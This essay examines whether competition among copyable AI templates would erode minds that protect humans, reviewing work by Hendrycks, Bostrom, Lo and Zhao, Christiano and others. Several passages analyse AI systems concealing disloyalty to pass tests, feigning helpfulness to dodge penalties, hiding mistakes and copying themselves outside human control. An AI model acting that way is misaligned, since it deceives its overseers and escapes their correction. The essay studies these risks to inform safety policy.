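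Boudry and Friederich draw on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree. He places populations in a "Darwinian space" whose dimensions include how faithfully individuals are copied and how far their success depends on their own features rather than luck. In the clearest cases, copying is accurate but still produces a steady supply of small variations. Boudry and Friederich class most computer viruses as marginal because they multiply at different rates but don't mutate. Templates under strict reversion would be marginal for the same reason. Selection could change how common the existing templates were, but it could not gradually build a new kind of mind from them.

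For AI, Boudry and Friederich think the most important dimension is how far intelligent agents direct the process. They compare AI development to domestication, which biologists usually define by human control of reproduction. House cats barely qualify as domesticated because most choose their own mates. Dog breeders had much more control and often killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. As a result, many breeds became meek and obedient, even though competition among the dogs was as ruthless as any in nature.

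Boudry and Friederich argue that developers, customers and regulators could likewise select for docile AI, even in a fiercely competitive market. They note that nuclear power became safer over the decades, contrary to predictions that competition would erode its safety standards. They accept that AI is harder to regulate because it has far more uses and its workings are more opaque. They also warn that domesticated AI is not necessarily safe. Breeders have produced vicious fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for lethality while keeping full control over their reproduction.

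Boudry and Friederich's argument is more effective against Hendrycks than against the concern about protective templates. They doubt that markets would make AI selfish, but protective minds could become rare without any mind becoming selfish. In the earlier example, the operators reduced the share of protective minds by favouring fast workers, even though the population was completely domesticated.

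### The dispute over evolvable AI

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make a similar distinction in *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026. They contrast "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction, with "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They expect selfish replication in an ecosystem to produce cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even among very simple systems.

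Müller and colleagues consider the breeder scenario less likely to end in catastrophe, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, but they doubt that it would last. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains why. AI developers select for intelligence, which helps AI escape human control, unlike most of the traits that farmers bred into plants and animals. Imperfect control over reproduction also selects most strongly for traits that evade it, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

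A similar problem could affect tests of templates. If an operator deletes every template that fails a loyalty test, the survivors include the loyal ones and any that concealed their disloyalty. Exact copying would keep templates from getting better at concealment over time, but each round of testing could still make the disloyal templates that pass more common.

Boudry replied in the same journal in July with a commentary, *Domesticated, not feral*. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but thought the paper overstated how close it was. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in *Reply to Boudry* that even breeding can go wrong. Evaluators can judge complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Systems that deceive people also gain leverage over them, which could help the systems copy themselves with inherited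 variations. Müller and colleagues cited experiments in which AI systems replicated without explicit prompting and exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies. They argued that because some experts think the collapse of society is possible, policy should address the worst outcomes before the danger is obvious.

In a later response, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry points out that dog breeders also judged by outward traits for thousands of years, without understanding genetics. He objects that precaution can also do harm, such as deaths caused by suspending a useful vaccine. His main argument is that a deployed language model has no stake in deception comparable to a moth's, since the model's future propagation doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. The false markings on a moth's wings evolved because the genes behind them spread when the markings fooled predators.

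This may be true of a model whose developer chooses its successor on other grounds, but it would be false of digital workers if employers ordered more copies of whichever template received the best reviews. A template whose instances hid their mistakes would then get better reviews and be copied more, even if those instances had no desire to spread.

### From breeding to an ecosystem

The two sides agree that the regimes differ in their selection pressures and in who controls reproduction. Boudry writes in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that everything depends on these two factors. Boudry and Friederich describe a case that would clearly cross the line between the regimes, in which members of a population begin copying themselves without permission and competing for computing time and money. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents for this reason.

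Humans could also lose control gradually. In a market, a person or firm may approve every copy while nobody chooses the overall mix, and Boudry and Friederich accept that such competition can produce results no participant intended. Müller and colleagues think open-weight AI, which anyone can download and modify, could lead to an ecosystem. Each user can still act as a breeder, but no one controls the whole population. Operators might go further and let software start new copies of whichever template earned the most that day, or let digital minds keep their wages and spend them on hardware. Humans would then have set the original rules but would no longer decide which templates to copy.

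Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators need a measurable way to identify this change. They propose checking an AI system and its surrounding software for five properties:

- It can replicate or start new instances on its own.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or other features persist and pass to later versions.
- Something creates variation in those features, such as rewriting or further training.
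- Some versions do better than others because of rewards, market performance or success at evading control.
- It has access to outside resources, such as cloud computing or robots.

Reversion removes one source of variation but doesn't necessarily break this loop. The emulated accountants described earlier left notes for the next day's copies. If those copies could rewrite the notes, and operators kept the versions that led to the most work, the notes could evolve while the template stayed the same. Testing the saved template would not reveal the change, because the new instructions would be in the notes.

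Restoring human control would be harder than keeping it, because operators would have to find and stop copies that could hide or move elsewhere. Müller and colleagues want complete central control over AI reproduction from the start, while Boudry expects that we would need domesticated AI systems to hunt down feral ones. If AI systems did escape human control, Boudry and Friederich think that sufficiently intelligent ones would plan their own development instead of leaving it to competition. The future of protective templates would then depend on what those systems wanted their successors to value.

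## Are templates that protect humans copied less?

Selection favours whichever templates are copied more, whether they protect humans or are indifferent to them. To expect protective minds to become a smaller share of the population, we must also assume that protecting humans loses a template more copies than it gains.

### Bostrom's two scenarios

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom 2004) describes two futures in which competition eliminates traits that most people value. In the first, emulations buy mental skills from specialist suppliers. An emulation might rent one module for arithmetic, another for language and eventually one that manages its whole life. Emulations that keep doing these things themselves are less efficient, and over time the others outcompete them. If the assembled modules aren't conscious, the result could be a rich and technologically advanced society that contains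 nobody whose welfare matters.

In the second future, workers remain conscious but do only repetitive, high-intensity work. Humour, friendship, art and sport disappear because they no longer help anyone multiply.

One objection is that humans evolved through competition and still tell jokes. Bostrom replies that people today are badly adapted to their surroundings in the evolutionary sense. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity, and few do. Humans also reproduce slowly, so preferences that don't maximize descendants can last a long time, whereas emulations might double their numbers within days.

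Some apparently useless behaviour helps animals to reproduce. A peacock's tail shows that its owner is healthy enough to grow it, and art or wit might serve a similar purpose among digital minds. Bostrom doubts that we can rely on this, because digital minds may not reproduce sexually and an auditor could inspect a mind directly, which would take fewer resources than an extravagant display. If customers wanted templates that protect humans, inspection could help those templates spread by letting customers identify them.

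Neither scenario concerns minds that protect humans, but the same reasoning applies to them. Defending human property rights, like pursuing a hobby, leaves less time for earning the money that pays for copies. Bostrom also sees a limit to reversion. He argues that even error-free copying would achieve nothing if the original population already included some individuals bent on multiplying, because they would come to dominate it.

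Bostrom argues that we have no strong reason to believe or disbelieve that evolution will lead to either future by default. He is disputing the confidence that evolution will keep producing good results. His scenarios show that traits we value could be a competitive disadvantage, but leave open how large the disadvantage would be and whether anyone would accept it to keep those traits.

### Hendrycks's case for selfish AI

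*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) makes the stronger claim that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and may become a dominant force in AI development, and that the most influential AI systems will therefore probably be selfish.

A system is "selfish" here if it behaves in ways that spread its own information, often at the expense of others, whatever its motives. Lions that kill their rivals' cubs are selfish in this sense, even though they don't understand genetics. Template B, which is only indifferent to humans, could also be selfish if its instances were copied more because they neglected human interests.

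Hendrycks's main mechanism is that scruples limit an agent's options. He imagines firms giving AI agents different constraints, so that one must never break the law while another only has to avoid getting caught. The second can do everything the first can, and will do better whenever an undetected crime would be profitable. Firms then copy the more successful agent. This mechanism depends on how often harmful actions are profitable and how often someone detects and punishes them. If customers abandon any supplier whose agents break the law, the extra options are worth little.

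Evolution has also produced a good deal of cooperation, and Hendrycks considers whether the same mechanisms would protect humans:

- **Reciprocity** favours helping those who can return the favour. Humans may have little to offer once AI systems are much more capable than they are.
- **Kin selection** favours helping relatives, because they are likely to carry the same genes. AI systems would be much more closely related to one another than to humans. This is especially true of instances of one template.
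- **Group selection** favours groups whose members cooperate. A group that included humans would lose to one made up entirely of AI systems unless the humans contributed something.

Hendrycks also considers whether more intelligent systems would discover that harming humans is wrong. This would protect humans only if moral truths exist, reason can discover them, acting on them is good for humans, and AI systems do act on them. He thinks each of these is possible, but wouldn't bet humanity's future on all of them being true.

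In a reply to Hendrycks, Schneider-Joseph asks whether altruism that AI systems learned while humans were still useful might be "sticky" and persist afterwards. He also notes that people sometimes care about animals that can do nothing for them in return. Reversion would make altruism extremely sticky within a template, but operators could still make fewer copies of that template once its altruism no longer benefited them.

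### The free-rider problem

Digital minds might benefit when humans flourish, since humans may maintain power stations, buy services or run courts that everyone uses. But if these benefits go to every template, they wouldn't by themselves cause selection to favour minds that protect humans.

Suppose the 900 protective instances of A each give up 1% of their copying to help humans, and this help improves the economy enough to raise every template's copying rate by 3%. A's copying rate is then 0.99 × 1.03, or about 1.02, while B's is 1.03. Both grow faster than they would have without the help, but because both receive the 3% increase, the ratio of A to B still falls by 1% each round. As A becomes rarer, it provides less help, and eventually the benefit disappears for everyone.

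Bostrom describes a similar problem on the demand side. A million people might all want minds with valuable lives to exist in the distant future. Each knows that their own contribution would make almost no difference, so each spends the money on something else, and the minds they all wanted disappear. Economists call this kind of benefit a public good, and markets usually supply too little of it.

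To survive competition, a protective template therefore needs an advantage its rivals lack. The most obvious one would be that people deliberately copy the minds that help them.

### Cowen's demand for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen objected that Hendrycks had left this choice out. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a post on Marginal Revolution, he complained that Hendrycks had reached an extreme conclusion through verbal argument alone, although evolutionary biology and economics both have many formal models. Cowen wanted to see two things in such a model.

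Cowen argued that people will copy and recommend AI systems that please them, at least in the early days. He asked how much ruthlessness people want in their agents, and said he doesn't look for ruthless employees or research assistants himself. His argument is close to the idea of AI as a domesticated population.

The other was the principal-agent contract, an arrangement for paying someone whose work the employer can't fully observe. Cowen suggested that if AI systems are indifferent to risk, suitable contracts might get the best possible results from them. If they dislike risk, they will do less than they should but may still do a fair amount. If they do nothing useful, people will stop investing in them, and they will be copied less.

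Harris has since provided one formal model, in which AI systems design their successors. Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao of MIT released *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* in November 2026. It addresses Cowen's first request more directly, because in its model human responses to AI behaviour determine how much each lineage reproduces.

### Helping humans as insurance

Lo and Zhao consider AI lineages that reproduce in cycles of training and deployment, each lasting about three months to a year. In every cycle, an instance either helps humans, which they call aligned, or devotes everything to its own reproduction, which they call self-directed. Each lineage inherits a trait f, the share of its instances that help humans.

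Helping reduces an instance's number of copies by a fraction c in a normal cycle. Each cycle also has a probability p of a shock that hits the whole lineage at once, such as a fault in shared software, a power shortage or a coordinated shutdown. After a shock, instances cannot reproduce until someone restores them.

Humans may choose whom to restore. They restore a helpful instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they target their help. They restore both kinds equally often if s is 50%, and every helpful instance but no self-directed ones if s is 100%.

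Lo and Zhao formalise the free-rider argument. They prove that if humans treat helpers and non-helpers alike, selection favours no helping at all, because helping reduces an instance's copying and brings it no better treatment. If humans favour helpers, selection can support some helping, even though it reduces copying in every normal cycle, because it works as insurance.

The simplest case shows why. Suppose targeting is perfect and a lineage can't restore itself. In a normal cycle, a self-directed instance leaves m copies and a helper leaves m × (1 − c), so the lineage grows by a factor of m × (1 − f × c). In a shock, only the helpers come back. If humans restore each of them as H instances, the lineage's growth factor is f × H. Because growth compounds over many cycles, the lineage that wins in the long run is the one with the highest average logarithm of growth:

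p × log(f × H) + (1 − p) × log(m × (1 − f × c))

This is highest when f = p ÷ c. A lineage with no helpers grows fastest in normal times, but the first shock destroys it. A lineage of only helpers survives every shock, but it has more helpers than it needs, which slows its growth in normal times.

Two further terms appear when targeting is imperfect and lineages can partly restore themselves. Let h be a lineage's capacity to restore itself, as a fraction of the human capacity to restore it. The share of helpers that selection favours is then:

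f = p ÷ c − (1 − p) × (1 − s) ÷ (2s − 1) − (1 − p) × h ÷ (2s − 1)

If the result is negative, the favoured share is zero, and if it is above 1, every instance helps. Lo and Zhao call the three terms hedge, leakage and substitution. Leakage is the protection that humans mistakenly give self-directed instances, and substitution is the protection that a lineage provides for itself. Both reduce the benefit of earning protection by helping.

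### A worked case

Suppose a shock occurs in 2% of cycles and helping reduces normal copying by 10%. With perfect targeting and no self-restoration, selection favours a lineage with 0.02 ÷ 0.10, or 20%, helpers. That lineage would outgrow one made up entirely of helpers by about 5% per cycle.

If humans target with 95% accuracy, leakage reduces the favoured share to about 14.6%. If the lineage can also restore itself at a tenth of the human capacity, the share falls to about 3.7%.

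Lo and Zhao derive the points at which it reaches zero. Humans must target more accurately than:

((1 − p) × c × (1 + h) + p) ÷ ((1 − p) × c + 2p)

Without self-restoration, the accuracy humans need is 0.118 ÷ 0.138, or about 85.5%. Humans who correctly distinguished helpers from non-helpers five times out of six (about 83.3%) would therefore not sustain any helping.

A lineage's self-sufficiency must also remain below:

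(2s − 1) × p ÷ ((1 − p) × c) − (1 − s)

With perfect targeting, the limit is about 0.20. If a lineage could restore itself only a fifth as well as humans could, selection would not favor helping humans. If targeting is 95% accurate, the limit is about 0.13.

These results depend on some instances in a lineage being able to help while others don't. That isn't possible if a template gives all its instances the same firm disposition. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), a companion paper by Brennan, Lo and Zhao, gives an example in which the environment rewards completing a task in 80% of generations and good conduct in the other 20%. If every copy pursues the task, the entire lineage disappears the first time the environment rewards conduct.

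Lo and Zhao find that when all of a lineage's instances act together, selection favours either full helping or none. We can also use their condition to predict whether template A, whose instances always help, would outgrow template B, whose instances never do. In the worked case, with no self-restoration, A would outgrow B only if humans targeted with more than about 99.4% accuracy. With perfect targeting, A would lose if B could restore itself at even 0.6% of the human capacity.

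Insurance therefore preserves a habit of helping occasionally much better than it preserves thoroughly protective templates. At 95% accuracy, B gains on A by about 4.5% per cycle on average, even though a lineage with 14.6% helpers would outgrow both. An operator could get that mixture by running both templates, but most of the population would then be B.

Rewards in normal times offer protective templates a better prospect, and they come closer to what Cowen had in mind. Suppose humans give the instances they favour extra copies equal to a fraction B of normal copying. (This B is a reward, unrelated to the template.) Selection favours full helping whenever:

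(2s − 1) × B ≥ c

At 95% accuracy, a reward of about 11% would offset a 10% loss. Lo and Zhao compare this to Hamilton's rule in biology, under which an animal's sacrifice for a relative can spread if the relative's benefit, multiplied by how closely the two are related, exceeds what the animal loses. In their comparison, the accuracy with which humans target the reward takes the place of kinship. Humans who reliably copy their helpers could therefore have an effect similar to kinship's, even though, as Hendrycks points out, humans and AI systems aren't relatives.

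Lo and Zhao's model only partly meets Cowen's second request. Its instances inherit fixed tendencies and don't bargain or respond to contracts. It also leaves out the companies that deploy AI systems, which come between those systems and selection.

Nobody knows realistic values for the main quantities, especially how often a shock would wipe out every instance that humans failed to restore. Lo and Zhao sampled 400,000 combinations from broad ranges, with shocks in 0.1% to 5% of cycles and costs between 2% and 50%. They assumed no rewards and no self-restoration. Selection favoured at least some helping in 7.9% of combinations, and in 48.5% when they assumed highly accurate targeting. These figures depend on the chosen ranges and aren't probabilities of real outcomes, but they suggest that restoration alone is a fragile source of protection.

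### Why the conditions may not last

Even if humans begin with accurate targeting and dependent AI systems, selection may undermine both.

A lineage can invest in its own recovery, for example by buying backup hardware. Helping humans and investing in backups both reduce copying now to improve survival later, so selection favours whichever improves survival more for the same loss of copies. In the worked case at 95% accuracy, a lineage that gives up 1% of normal copying to help humans gains extra restoration equal to 9% of the human capacity. Once giving up the same 1% for backups yields more than that, the favoured amount of helping drops straight to zero, and lineages invest in backups instead.

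Population growth can have a similar effect without any new technology. If humans can restore only a fixed number of instances, each instance's share shrinks as the AI population grows. Suppose a lineage's self-restoration starts at 5% of the human capacity per instance. With perfect targeting, helping humans no longer gives the lineage an advantage once the population has roughly quadrupled, because self-restoration then exceeds 20% of the human capacity per instance. Lo and Zhao show that this loss becomes permanent if the AI population can keep growing without human help. If it can't, shocks shrink the population again and helping can return. Growth also matters less when one repair, such as a software patch, works for every instance.

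Targeting takes effort because people must find out which AI systems are helpful. If everyone benefits from the resulting good behaviour, people who skip this effort do better than those who make it. Lo and Zhao therefore find a second free-rider problem, among humans. When the benefits are entirely shared, selection eliminates the people who target. When those people keep some of the benefit for themselves, targeting can survive, but only if enough people do it from the start to make helping worthwhile for AI.

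This part of the argument seems weaker to me than the part about AI, because Lo and Zhao treat careful evaluation as a trait that people inherit. A human generation lasts 25 to 30 years, and a government could instead make everyone contribute to evaluation through taxes. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that their model leaves out the institutions and collective decisions on which real human responses depend.

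### Control and its aftermath

Humans can currently use a more direct method and restrict the copying of systems that behave badly. Lo and Zhao model this as a penalty that removes some of an instance's copies when evaluators judge it to be self-directed. Evaluators make mistakes, and AI lineages can avoid the penalty by spending resources to look helpful or to copy themselves through channels that humans don't control.

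In their example, helping reduces a template's copying by 10%, pretending to help reduces it by 15%, escaping reduces it by 20%, and evaluators are wrong 10% of the time. Genuine helpers are copied most only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Below that range, templates that ignore humans are copied more, even after the penalty. Above it, mistaken penalties reduce helpers' copying so much that pretenders are copied more. At a penalty of 90%, helpers keep 81.9% of their normal copying and pretenders keep 85%.

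In a related result, Harris finds that if deceiving human evaluators helps an AI system reproduce more than its real abilities alone would, selection favours deception as well as ability. He suggests basing reproduction on purely objective criteria instead of human judgement. This might work for speed or accuracy, but it is hard to think of an objective test for whether a mind would protect humans in a crisis.

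A successful penalty may also have only a temporary effect. Once control ends, the population moves towards the share of helpers that the remaining incentives support. Suppose helping lowers an instance's copying rate by 5% per cycle, shocks are rare, and humans no longer distinguish between helpers and others. Over 50 cycles, or about one human generation, the ratio of fully helpful instances to self-directed ones falls to about 0.95^50, or 7.7%, of its starting value. A population that started with 90% helpers would end up with about 41%.

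The decline can be much slower if humans continue to restore helpers first. Lo and Zhao simulated populations with 101 levels of helpfulness and ended control after 40 cycles of penalties and rewards. In the three cases tested, the average share of helpful actions was still at least 87% over the first 50 cycles after control ended, although it was falling towards 48%, 38% and 20%. The populations typically took between 600 and 2,200 cycles to get close to those values. People who checked on the AI population a generation after giving up control might therefore conclude that its good behaviour was permanent.

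### How large is the cost?

Most of these examples use disadvantages of 5% or 10% to make the effects easy to see. The disadvantage from protecting humans could be far smaller. The settlement that Shulman and Bostrom describe would leave humans only 0.01% of all resources.

Suppose protection costs template A 0.01% of its copying in each round, and A and B are otherwise equal. This is a reasonable translation if operators spend all their earnings on hardware for more copies, so that giving away 0.01% of income means making 0.01% fewer copies. Starting again from a ratio of 9 to 1, A and B are equal when 0.9999^t = 1/9, which gives:

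t = log(9) ÷ −log(0.9999) ≈ 22,000 rounds

That is about 420 years at one round a week, or 60 years at one round a day. The time is roughly inversely proportional to the cost:

| Cost of protection per round | Rounds for A to fall from 90% to 50% | At one round a week | At one round a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 22,000 | 420 years | 60 years |
| 0.1% | 2,200 | 42 years | 6 years |
| 1% | 219 | 4 years | 7 months |
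| 10% | 21 | 5 months | 3 weeks |

The first row assumes that each protective instance always gives the same small amount. If humans instead needed a fixed 0.01% of everyone's combined resources and only protective instances contributed, each would have to give more as their share of the population fell. Each would give 0.02% of its resources when they made up half of the population and 0.1% when they made up a tenth. Their share would then fall from 90% to 50% in about 16,000 rounds, or 44 years at one round a day.

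Other differences between templates could easily outweigh a 0.01% disadvantage from protecting humans. If A worked 0.02% faster than B, it would gain share despite protecting humans. The disadvantage becomes decisive when someone can produce a version of A that works just as fast but doesn't protect humans. Whether anyone would do so for such a small gain is uncertain, although an automated search for more efficient templates might find such a version without anyone intending to remove the protection.

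Templates that protect humans are no longer at a disadvantage if the same levy applies to every template, because all copying rates then fall in the same proportion. This holds whether the levy is 1% or 10%, as long as indifferent templates can't avoid it.

A levy equalises only what templates pay to humans, and doesn't compensate a protective instance for refusing profitable work that would harm humans. If such work made up 1% of the jobs on offer, and the instance sat idle instead of doing it, the instance would lose 1% of its income. With weekly rounds, that loss would be enough to reduce protective templates from 90% of the population to half in about four years.

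## Could a protective template simply copy itself as much as its rivals?

The losses calculated so far apply to templates that give up some copying in every round to act on their values. A mind that cares about the long run may not have to do that. It could spend all it earns on copies while competition lasts, exactly as an indifferent mind would, and help humans afterwards. The two minds would then copy at the same rate, so selection could not favour either.

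### Compete first, spend later

Shulman made this argument in 2012 about civilisations spreading through space. He imagined two that set out from neighbouring stars at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill the universe with people leading rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Although the Locusts spend nothing on happiness, Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians can also expand at almost full speed if they reach the most distant galaxies available before using their resources to create good lives.

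The Eudaimonians' values still put them at some disadvantage, because every probe has to carry an instruction to change course later. But a probe already carries a huge store of data for navigation and construction. Shulman suggests that the instruction might enlarge that store by one part in a billion and slow the probe by one part in a trillion. At that rate, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind when the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years. Meteorite impacts and uneven gaps between stars would affect their relative progress far more.

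A template with a disadvantage of one part in a trillion per round would take about 2.2 trillion rounds to fall from 90% of the population to half. At one round a day, that is six billion years.

The argument works only if the instruction survives copying, which error correction makes plausible, and if the race eventually ends. Shulman accepts that if unclaimed resources were unlimited, even a difference of one part in a trillion would eventually be decisive. In our universe, expansion carries distant galaxies out of reach, so the race stops long before such a small difference could decide it. Waiting until the race ends would take more self-control than most humans have, but a designer could build that self-control into a probe or save it in a template.

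### Christiano's assumption

Game theorists have a related argument about symmetric games in which an extra move never hurts. The second player can't have a winning strategy in such a game, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy.

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019) applied the idea to competition between humans and AI systems with conflicting goals. He assumed that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures about as much "flexible influence". Flexible influence means money, power and other resources that the holder can later use for any purpose. If the assumption holds, the operators of protective template A can match whatever the operators of indifferent template B do.

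In the discussion below the essay, Christiano explained that he meant this as a premise to use in other arguments. The researcher Wei Dai thought it made more sense as a goal that people should try to make true. For templates, Wei Dai's reading seems safer, because nothing guarantees that A can do everything B does.

Christiano's essay lists several ways the assumption can fail. AI systems and institutions may be easier to build when their goals are easy to check, and a firm can check a template's earnings much more easily than its concern for humans. Groups can also coordinate more easily around simple goals. Finally, only some values require humans to stay alive throughout.

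Threats are another exception, because the game-theory argument assumes that one side's loss is the other's gain. A game from the online debate over this assumption shows what can happen when it doesn't hold. Suppose the backers of A and B are competing for control of the hardware. A's backers move first, and each side can attack, wait or give way. An attack has a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of destroying everything. If both sides wait, each has an even chance of winning.

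A's backers value winning at 3 and a world run by B at 2, perhaps because some humans would survive in it. B's backers value winning at 3 and everything else at 0. On their turn, B's backers would attack, because they expect 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 from attacking and 1.5 from waiting. A's backers can foresee this, so waiting is worth only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to them. Attacking first is worth 1.8 and giving way is worth 2, so they give way, even though they move first and have the same options as B's backers.

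Wei Dai also objected that people may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it, so an AI that defers to its users' mistakes would do worse than one that ignores them. Christiano replied that the assistants he has in mind would learn from even more capable AI systems, whose judgements of which resources are useful would reflect everything a hostile AI knows. He was more worried that people would hand their resources to an AI because it seemed like a good idea.

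### Rivals that want only to spread

In a 2025 talk on whether good values can survive competition, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separated two problems that people often confuse. One arises in an arms race, where both sides would prefer smaller arsenals and so have a reason to agree on limits. He is fairly optimistic that better technology will make such agreements easier.

Bargaining doesn't help against rivals that value expansion for its own sake. Carlsmith imagines a rival that burns an entire galaxy to reach the next galaxy 1% faster. Anyone who wanted to use the galaxy, even to make paperclips, would consider this a terrible waste and might agree to stop. This rival would refuse, because it only wants to burn galaxies and move on. Similarly, a template that wants as many copies of itself as possible would have no reason to accept a deal in which everyone copies less.

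Carlsmith gives other cases in which good values could be a handicap. A mind that won't lie or steal has fewer options than one that will, as Hendrycks also argues. A mind that has to protect frail biological humans has a weakness that its rivals don't. Minds that don't care what their successors value don't have to use resources to prevent value drift, and reckless minds can act while careful ones are still thinking.

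He concludes that the assumption may well be false in important ways. But he admits that he is free to choose the rival that would do best against good values. It would be astonishing if no possible set of values had an advantage over ours, and even if a dangerous rival is possible, that doesn't mean anyone will create it.

Carlsmith also distinguishes the labour someone does from the values that direct it. Parents who hire a security guard rely on the guard's labour, but their own concern for their children directs it. Owners who care about humans could likewise run only template B, because it works faster, and spend the profits on protecting humans. They would lose nothing by choosing B, but every digital worker would be indifferent to humans, and protection would depend on the owners keeping control of those workers.

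### Testing the argument on reset minds

These arguments concern long-lived civilisations and AI systems in general. Applying them to minds that operators keep resetting requires inference, and the examples below extend the earlier arithmetic.

A civilisation that postpones happiness for a billion years can create just as many happy people later, but a template that lets today's humans starve can't compensate them. It therefore has to protect them now, though it could postpone giving them anything beyond the minimum. Suppose keeping humans alive takes 0.01% of template A's copying in each round, and A would like to give them 1%. If it gave 1% from the start, its share would fall from 90% to about 0.04% after 1,000 rounds. If it gave only the minimum, it would still have about 89%, and could give humans more if competition ended then.

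A can't postpone refusing to harm people either. If 1% of the jobs were harmful and A sat idle instead of doing them, it would lose as much as if it gave humans the full 1%. But if A could replace those jobs with ones that paid 99% as much, it would lose only 0.01% of its income. A protective template's survival may therefore depend less on what it gives humans than on whether it can find other work.

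Resetting makes it harder to copy a rival's methods. Suppose B's operators find a technique that raises B's copying rate by 5%. An instance of A that notices the technique can pass it on only if it leaves a record or A's operators save a new template. B's instances forget too, so resetting alone doesn't favour either side. Testing does favour B, because A's operators have to check that each new template still protects humans, while B's operators can skip this.

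If A starts with 90% of the population and those checks delay it by ten rounds, its share falls to about 84.7% and stays there, since the two templates are then equal again. But each further technique that B adopts ten rounds earlier than A lowers A's share again, to about 44% after five such delays. Faster testing would help. So would written instructions that teach A's instances the technique without changing the template, though the operators would have to make sure that the instructions didn't affect the instances' values.

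A reset mind also can't tell when to stop competing, so someone has to inform each instance that competition has ended. Whoever controls that message can decide whether humans ever receive the promised help. A rival could forge the message early so that A wastes resources, or suppress it so that A keeps competing indefinitely.

The most serious difficulty is that A doesn't protect humans while it imitates B. If A behaves exactly like B for thirty years, humans live with thirty years of indifference and can't tell the two apart by watching them work. In Lo and Zhao's model, humans can sustain helpful behaviour only by rewarding or restoring helpers more often than others, and a helper that hides its values forgoes that advantage. If an operator interviewed A, A would promise to protect people later, but a deceptive template would promise the same. Inspecting A's mind directly might show whether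 A was sincere, but only if the inspectors could recognise a value that had never affected its behaviour.

### Would selection favour patience?

The strategy requires a mind to wait a long time for what it wants, and selection might produce minds that are good at this. Economists have studied how evolution could shape human patience. In *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, Rogers assumes that human preferences have reached an evolutionary balance, in which no mutation that changed them could spread. He calculates that the long-term interest rate should then be ln(2) per generation, or about 2% a year.

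In *Evolution of time preference by natural selection*, a commentary on this work, Collins explains where the figure comes from. A mother could keep a benefit for herself at 20 or pass it on to her daughter when the daughter is 20. Either would have the same reproductive years ahead at that age. But the daughter is half related to her mother, so if the population isn't growing, a benefit to her is worth half as much in evolutionary terms, which is a discount of one half per generation.

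By extension, this reason for impatience would not apply to exact copies. A later instance of a template is as closely related to an earlier one as possible, so in a stable population selection would favour valuing a copy in the next round as much as a copy now. In a growing population, early copies are worth more because they can multiply. If every template grows by 5% a round, 100 copies now are worth 105 in the next round. A patient template would therefore buy copies before anything else, as Shulman's argument requires.

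Some evidence suggests that selection can change how patient humans are. In *Selection, Patience, and the Interest Rate*, Stefanski and Trew (2020) argue that interest rates have fallen for centuries because societies have become more patient. They note that patience varies between people, persists across generations and is associated with having more children. Their model uses modern data to estimate how patience was distributed in the past, and it matches the historical fall in interest rates. This supports their explanation but doesn't rule out others, and human reproduction is only a rough guide to how employers choose which templates to copy.

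Waiting also requires an instance that ends tonight to care about what later copies will do, since it won't be there to benefit. Selection could favour templates with this kind of patience over those whose instances spend their wages on themselves. But it would favour patient protectors and patient copiers equally, and the protectors would fall behind as soon as they started spending. If A waited 1,000 rounds and then gave up 1% of its copying for humans while B kept multiplying, A would fall from 90% to half in another 219 rounds. Shulman's Eudaimonians avoid this because they begin spending only when there are no more galaxies to claim. Templates that compete for hardware on one planet may never reach such a point.

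### Wanting copies for their own sake

Selection might go further and favour minds that value copies directly. Bostrom suggests that if technology and society stopped changing, humans might evolve a direct desire for reproductive success, or an instinctive aversion to contraception. Among minds that can copy themselves at will, even a slight preference for copying could matter. A commenter in *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, imagines a population in which 99% of people make one copy a year, while the other 1% make an extra copy every ten years. If each copy replaces the previous one, as under reversion, the second group becomes the majority after about 48 years.

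Hanson argues in *On Evolved Values* (2021) that evolution has given humans a jumble of habits and desires that once led to more descendants. He expects that, with enough further selection, our descendants will simply know that they want descendants. He thinks a simple, abstract goal would be more useful in varied surroundings, because a mind could work out how to pursue it anywhere. This applies to both biological and artificial descendants, and under any regulator. If a democratic world government or an autocrat decided who could reproduce, selection would favour minds that gained influence over the government or won the autocrat's approval.

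Hanson's reasoning also supports part of Shulman's argument. Hanson says that selection favours values that lead to the same behaviour as wanting descendants, at least in the conditions where selection took place. A patient protector behaves this way for as long as it competes. Hanson's prediction depends on conditions changing, so that minds which want copies only as a means sometimes misjudge what to do or decide that it is time to stop.

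Under strict reversion, a direct desire for copies can only come from one of the original templates or from a new one. Operators who keep saving improved templates could introduce it, and so could digital minds that design their own successors.

### Whether design can escape selection

Designers might try to prevent this by deliberately choosing their successors' values, but Hanson doubts that would work for long. In *Will Design Escape Selection?*, he argues that plans have shaped many details of history, but that competition between species, cultures, nations and firms best explains its overall trends. People tend to imagine good futures as the result of design. H. G. Wells, for example, attributed the dystopia of *The Time Machine* to selection and the utopia of *Things to Come* to conscious planning.

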